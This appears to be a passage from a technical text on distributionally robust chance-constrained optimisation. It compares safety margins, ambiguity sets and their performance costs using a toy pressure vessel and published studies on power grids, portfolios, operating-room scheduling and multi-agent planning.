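*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) adds an allowance for how the next plan will change other agents' behavior. In its example, a car near a pedestrian starts with a safety distance large enough to be safe, and the designer measures how far the pedestrian strays from a predicted path. Before the car changes its plan, the method adds the largest further deviation that the change could cause, computed from known limits on how strongly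 each agent's movement depends on the other's.

The same idea works for the vessel. Suppose the fluctuation never exceeds five standard deviations, so raising the setting by one unit moves any fluctuation by at most 0.5. The controller can then move from 0 to 5.12, because the remaining margin of 4.88 covers the measured 2.33 plus an allowance of 0.5 × 5.12. After measuring the fluctuations there, it can move to 6.03 and then to 6.19. The harm rate stays below 1% throughout, apart from sampling error. The first step goes much further than the growing order-1 ball's limit of 0.82 because the engineer has limited how far every outcome can move, not just the average movement.

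The method needs the limit on sensitivity to be correct. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may switch from waiting to walking when the car speeds up slightly, and a modest limit does not allow for such a jump. The guarantee also has a chance of failing at each update, so a long series of updates needs a stricter confidence level for each one.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses similar sensitivity limits for teams of agents. It notes that other approaches guarantee only convergence to a stable distribution or the right error rate averaged over a long run. Neither ensures that the next plan is safe.

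Measuring after each step also works only if the response appears quickly. Suppose the vessel's fluctuations grow only after a month at a new setting. A controller that measures for a week at 5.12 still records a standard deviation of 1, so it moves next to 6.82 instead of 6.03. Once the fluctuations grow, the vessel bursts 2.9% of the time.

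## How much performance is given up for how much safety?

A robust constraint makes the vessel safer only by lowering its setting, so any gain in safety reduces output. The table shows this tradeoff for an order-1 Wasserstein ball around the nominal distribution, with a 1% limit. A radius of zero gives the nominal rule.

| Radius | Highest permitted setting | Harm rate if the model is right | Harm rate if the standard deviation is 1.5 |
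|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.67 | 1% | 6% |
| 0.005 | 6.86 | 0.08% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 6.34 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 5.33 | 0.0002% | 0.09% |
| 0.04 | 3.33 | practically zero | 0.0004% |

If the standard deviation is 1.5, raising the radius from 0 to 0.01 reduces the payoff by 17% and removes most of the harm. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.04 reduces the payoff by another 26% of its original value, although little harm is left to remove. The lost payoff grows almost linearly with the radius because the margin includes θ/ε, while the harm rate falls as fast as the tail of the true distribution.

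A small radius provides less safety when the true distribution has a heavy tail. For a Student t with three degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1.5, the harm rate is 1.2% at a radius of 0.01 and still 0.2% at a radius of 0.04.

### Measured curves

Bomze and colleagues measured such a curve in 2026 for the problem described earlier, in which a planner divides a fixed total among several options and the loss depends on a random matrix. Their test had ten options and only 20 sample matrices. The planner had to keep the chance of the loss exceeding a threshold to at most 10%, and to make that threshold as low as possible. They repeated this with 20 different sets of sample matrices and checked each plan on 100,000 new matrices from the same distribution.

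| Radius | Average violation rate on new data | Runs that met the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.1% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 6.3% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 3.8% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 100% |

With radii close to zero, the violation rate was about 30%, three times the 10% limit. Each extra 0.1 of radius then cut the rate by roughly 40%. (One sentence in the paper gives about 0.9 as the radius that meets the limit on average, which contradicts this table.) At a radius of 0.2, the average rate was almost exactly 10%, but more than half the runs exceeded the limit, so an average near the limit is not enough for a designer who gets only one sample.

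The sum-of-distances theorem implies that each extra 0.1 of radius raises the threshold by 0.1/ε, or 1.0, once the radius is large enough that every sample loss lies below the threshold. Someone who knew the true distribution could achieve a threshold of 8.0, so each increase worsens performance by about an eighth of that.

These radii are far too small for the ball to contain the true distribution. With 20 matrices, the entry whose sample average is furthest from its true mean is typically off by about 10, and the radius must be at least that large. The limit held in most runs at about a thirtieth of that radius, which helps performance, but the coverage argument doesn't explain this result and gives a designer no guarantee at a radius that small.

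The gain from a small radius can be hard to detect in average losses. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) built portfolios of ten assets from 60 observations and measured the average loss in the worst 5% of cases on 10,000 new draws. Over 50 repetitions, this loss was 0.0321 with no ball, 0.0337 with a radius of 0.0001 and 0.0307 with a radius of 0.001. Each figure has a standard error of 0.0006, so the improvement of about 4% at a radius of 0.001 could be noise.

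Some of the performance lost in such experiments comes from the solution method rather than the ambiguity set. Chen and colleagues show that multiplying every signed distance in the CVaR approximation by the same factor κ below 1 has the same effect as increasing the radius from θ to θ/κ. A planner who uses a cruder approximation than necessary may therefore be giving up performance to protect against a larger ball than the one in the problem statement.

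### Power grids

Grid operators must schedule power stations before they know how much wind there will be. Reserve capacity covers forecast errors, but it costs money even when nobody uses it. Li, Jiang and Mathieu (2018) made an early comparison of ambiguity sets for this problem in *Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow Assuming Unimodal Distributions*. They added two wind farms to a standard test grid with 30 connection points and allowed each operating limit to be violated at most 5% of the time.

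Li and colleagues tested sets of distributions that had the same means and covariances but differed in what they assumed about the distribution's peak. They estimated the means and covariances from either all 10,000 simulated forecast errors or 1,000 of them, then counted how often at least one limit was violated on test data.

| Assumption | Cost, full pool | Violations | Cost, 1,000 errors | Violations |
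|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and covariance only | 26,160 | 0.1% | 21,845 | 0.4% |
| One peak, anywhere | 19,982 | 1.0% | 17,949 | 3.6% |
| One peak, in an estimated range | 19,818–19,982 | 1.0–1.1% | 17,876–17,909 | 3.7–3.8% |
| One peak, at the mean | 19,818 | 1.2% | 16,791 | 6.5% |
| One peak, at an estimated point | 18,993–19,547 | 1.4–1.8% | 15,250–16,759 | 6.8–16.6% |

Assuming that the distribution has a single peak lowered the cost in every configuration, by at least 24% with the full pool and 18% with the smaller one. About three quarters of the saving with the full pool came from buying less reserve. The plain moment set kept violations far below the 5% limit, so most of its extra cost paid for more safety than the limit required.

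The full-pool columns are a weak test because the planner had already used all the available data to set the moments. With 1,000 errors, the plans that fixed the location of the peak missed the 5% target. The location matters because, for a given mean and variance, it determines which way the distribution is skewed. Li and colleagues compare two distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. One peaks at −1 and has a long upper tail, so a 10% limit requires a margin of 1.8. The other peaks at 1 and requires only 0.925. A planner who mistakes the first for the second would set a margin about half as large as needed.

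Even the plan based on the plain moment set cost less with less data, although its assumptions had not changed. The smaller sample had probably understated the spread of the errors. The plans that let the peak lie anywhere, or anywhere in a range, had enough slack to compensate. The study has no plan based on a single estimated distribution, so its results show how the costs of the ambiguity sets compare, but not how much robustness itself adds to the cost.

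In a more recent grid study, *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy*, Brock, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examine how much caution the sample size alone requires. They use the relative-entropy set from the optimality theorem in the second section and prove that the robust constraint amounts to requiring the plan to satisfy every limit in a certain number of the recorded cases. In their example, an operator has 100 past records and wants all limits to hold at least 90% of the time. The robust rule lets the plan fail in two records, whereas a nominal planner would allow ten.

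The rule becomes less cautious as data accumulate. With 1,000 records, the same formula lets the plan fail in 69 of them, or 6.9%, up from 2%. Brock and colleagues also prove that, as the sample grows, no other method with the same guarantee has a lower generation cost. They report that earlier approximations could be overly conservative on test grids with 14 and 300 connection points. However, the rule counts failures in past records, so it offers no protection if next year's forecast errors come from a different distribution.

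### Operating rooms and portfolios

Hospital planners face a similar problem, with costs in place of harm. A schedule based on an estimated distribution of surgery durations can look cheap but lead to overtime and delays. *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (Tsang, Shehadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares such schedules with robust ones that assume only the mean and range of each duration. The robust models minimize the fixed costs plus the worst-case average or CVaR of the operating costs. That total is pessimistic, so the realized cost is less likely to exceed it. Using public data and a case study from a New York health system, the paper found that ignoring uncertainty and ambiguity in the durations had negative consequences.

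Managers can easily supply a mean and a range, but a set defined by these alone is much less useful for a strict harm limit. Suppose the vessel's fluctuation has mean 0 and lies between −5 and 5. The set then includes a distribution that puts half its probability at each end. Any setting at which a fluctuation of 5 would burst the vessel has a worst-case harm probability of at least 50%, so a 1% limit and a 49% limit both permit only the settings at which the vessel withstands a fluctuation of 5. Knowing the mean lowers the worst-case average cost but doesn't reduce the safety margin either limit requires.

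Portfolio tests show that a valid bound on cost does not guarantee a safer decision. Guo rebuilt portfolios of 49 US industries every month from December 2007 to December 2025, minimizing a mix of average loss and CVaR. The first column of figures gives the share of months in which the bound on cost passed a check against later returns.

| Method | Bound held | Net return | Volatility | Largest fall |
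|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | – | 10.3% | 21.0% | 55.3% |
| Past data, bootstrap radius | 80.6% | 9.0% | 16.9% | 47.8% |
| Normal model, learned radius | 87.5% | 10.4% | 20.1% | 53.4% |
| Normal model, enlarged radius | 91.7% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 55.1% |

Enlarging the radius around the normal model made the bound hold more often, mainly because the bound was higher, but the portfolio became slightly more volatile and its largest fall was deeper. The ball penalizes a portfolio in proportion to its largest single holding, so a large radius pushes the portfolio towards equal shares. The uncertainty intervals for returns overlap, so the table doesn't show that any method earned more than the others.

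The larger radius gave little protection in a crisis either. Portfolios that used it lost money at an annualized rate of about 60% during both the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 crash. Both periods were short, and a portfolio that has to stay fully invested in shares has few ways to avoid losses in a crash.

### Small samples and changed conditions

Except where they use Guo's market data, these tests draw their training and test data from the same source. They therefore measure protection against the error that comes from a small sample. They provide little evidence of protection against misspecification, which is the main reason to want a robust constraint in a safety case.

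The vessel table shows how misleading this can be. If engineers test the plans on new data from calm months, a radius of 0.01 looks wasteful, because it gives up 17% of the payoff to lower the harm rate to 0.01% when the rate already meets the limit without it. A designer who tunes the radius on those data will choose zero. The benefit appears only when the standard deviation rises to 1.5, and by then the nominal rule causes harm 6% of the time.

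Tests with a deliberate change are rarer and give mixed results. In the vehicle-prediction tests described earlier, a larger safety circle restored coverage for turning cars, but someone had to choose the extra distance. Adding a safety margin to the radius of Guo's misspecified model raised its coverage only from 19.4% to 33.2%. Across all the conditions in that experiment, the margin did not improve the decisions.

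*Shift-Aware Gaussian-Supremum Validation for Wasserstein-DRO CVaR Portfolios* (2025) describes the difficulty of choosing the radius for portfolios with a limit on CVaR. If the radius is too small, a change in market volatility can push the portfolio over its limit, but performance collapses if the radius is too large.

### Would a lower risk level do as well?

Critics of robust constraints argue that the worst-case distributions are implausible, so the planner gives up performance to guard against things that will never happen. Researchers who develop these methods partly agree, and *The Value of Including Unimodality Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* warns that unrealistic distributions in the set can make a solution more costly than necessary. Critics also argue that a planner could get the same safety by keeping the nominal model and lowering ε, or by adding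 a fixed margin.

This is exactly right for many sets. In the vessel, a ball of radius 0.01 and a nominal limit of 0.0125% permit the same highest setting. Hu and Hong proved that the Kullback–Leibler ball always reduces to a lower nominal limit, and Brock and colleagues' rule reduces to a lower permitted count. In Bomze and colleagues' problem, once all the sample losses are below the threshold, a larger radius only adds a constant to it and leaves the plan unchanged.

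The equivalence also covers two of the sets in the 30-bus study, because each requires a margin of a fixed number of standard deviations. A planner who assumed a normal distribution with the same moments would get the plain moment set's schedule by lowering the limit from 5% to about 0.0006%. Lowering it to 0.25% would give the schedule for the set that assumes a single peak, wherever it lies. Li and colleagues also found that the sets' ranking by reliability almost always matched their ranking by cost, so cheaper schedules were usually less reliable.

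Defenders can reply that the critics' planner still has to find the right number. A normal model gives no reason to replace 5% with 0.25%. With the single-peak set, that figure follows from a stated assumption, which others can question or test. Brock and colleagues' formula likewise gives the permitted count for any sample size. Even if the plan is the same, a designer can more easily defend it to a regulator with the assumption than with the bare number.

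The plans can also differ when the model is more wrong about some decisions than others. For the second pump from the previous section, the model assumes the fluctuation η has a standard deviation of 0.2, but the true value is 1. Suppose the model also assumes a standard deviation of 1 for ξ, when the true value is 1.5. The table compares rules that are each tuned to cause harm exactly 1% of the time in reality.

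| Rule | Main setting | Second pump | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower nominal limit, or a fixed extra margin | 4.18 | 2.00 | 6.18 |
| Order-1 Wasserstein ball | 5.47 | 1.24 | 6.71 |
| True distribution known | 6.14 | 0.71 | 6.85 |

Lowering the limit makes the whole plan more cautious but doesn't change the model's estimate that the second pump is almost free of risk. The optimizer therefore still runs that pump at its maximum, and the nominal limit has to fall to about 3 in 100 million to compensate. The ball treats an error in η as no less likely than an equal error in ξ, so it also penalizes use of the second pump. At the same true harm rate, it recovers about four fifths of the payoff that the simpler rules lose.

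The advantage disappears if the designer scales distances by the nominal standard deviations, because the ball then gives the same result as lowering ε. It would also have disappeared if the model had understated both standard deviations by the same proportion, because lowering ε would then have found the best plan, and a ball could at most have matched it.

Experiments rarely settle this dispute because most compare methods at the same stated ε instead of the same measured violation rate. In the 30-bus study, the closest to a fair comparison is between the method that assumes the error distribution could peak anywhere and the one that assumes it peaks within an estimated range. With 1,000 errors, their violation rates differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points and their costs by less than half a percent.

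The experiments also use loose limits. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give 5% or less as a typical risk level, and the grid and matrix studies above use 5% or 10%. The performance lost to robustness at those levels is a poor guide to the loss at much stricter ones. Tightening the limit from 5% to one in a million multiplies the normal margin by about three and the moment-set margin by about 230. A grid operator who can find a feasible schedule with a plain moment set at 5% would probably find none at one in a million.
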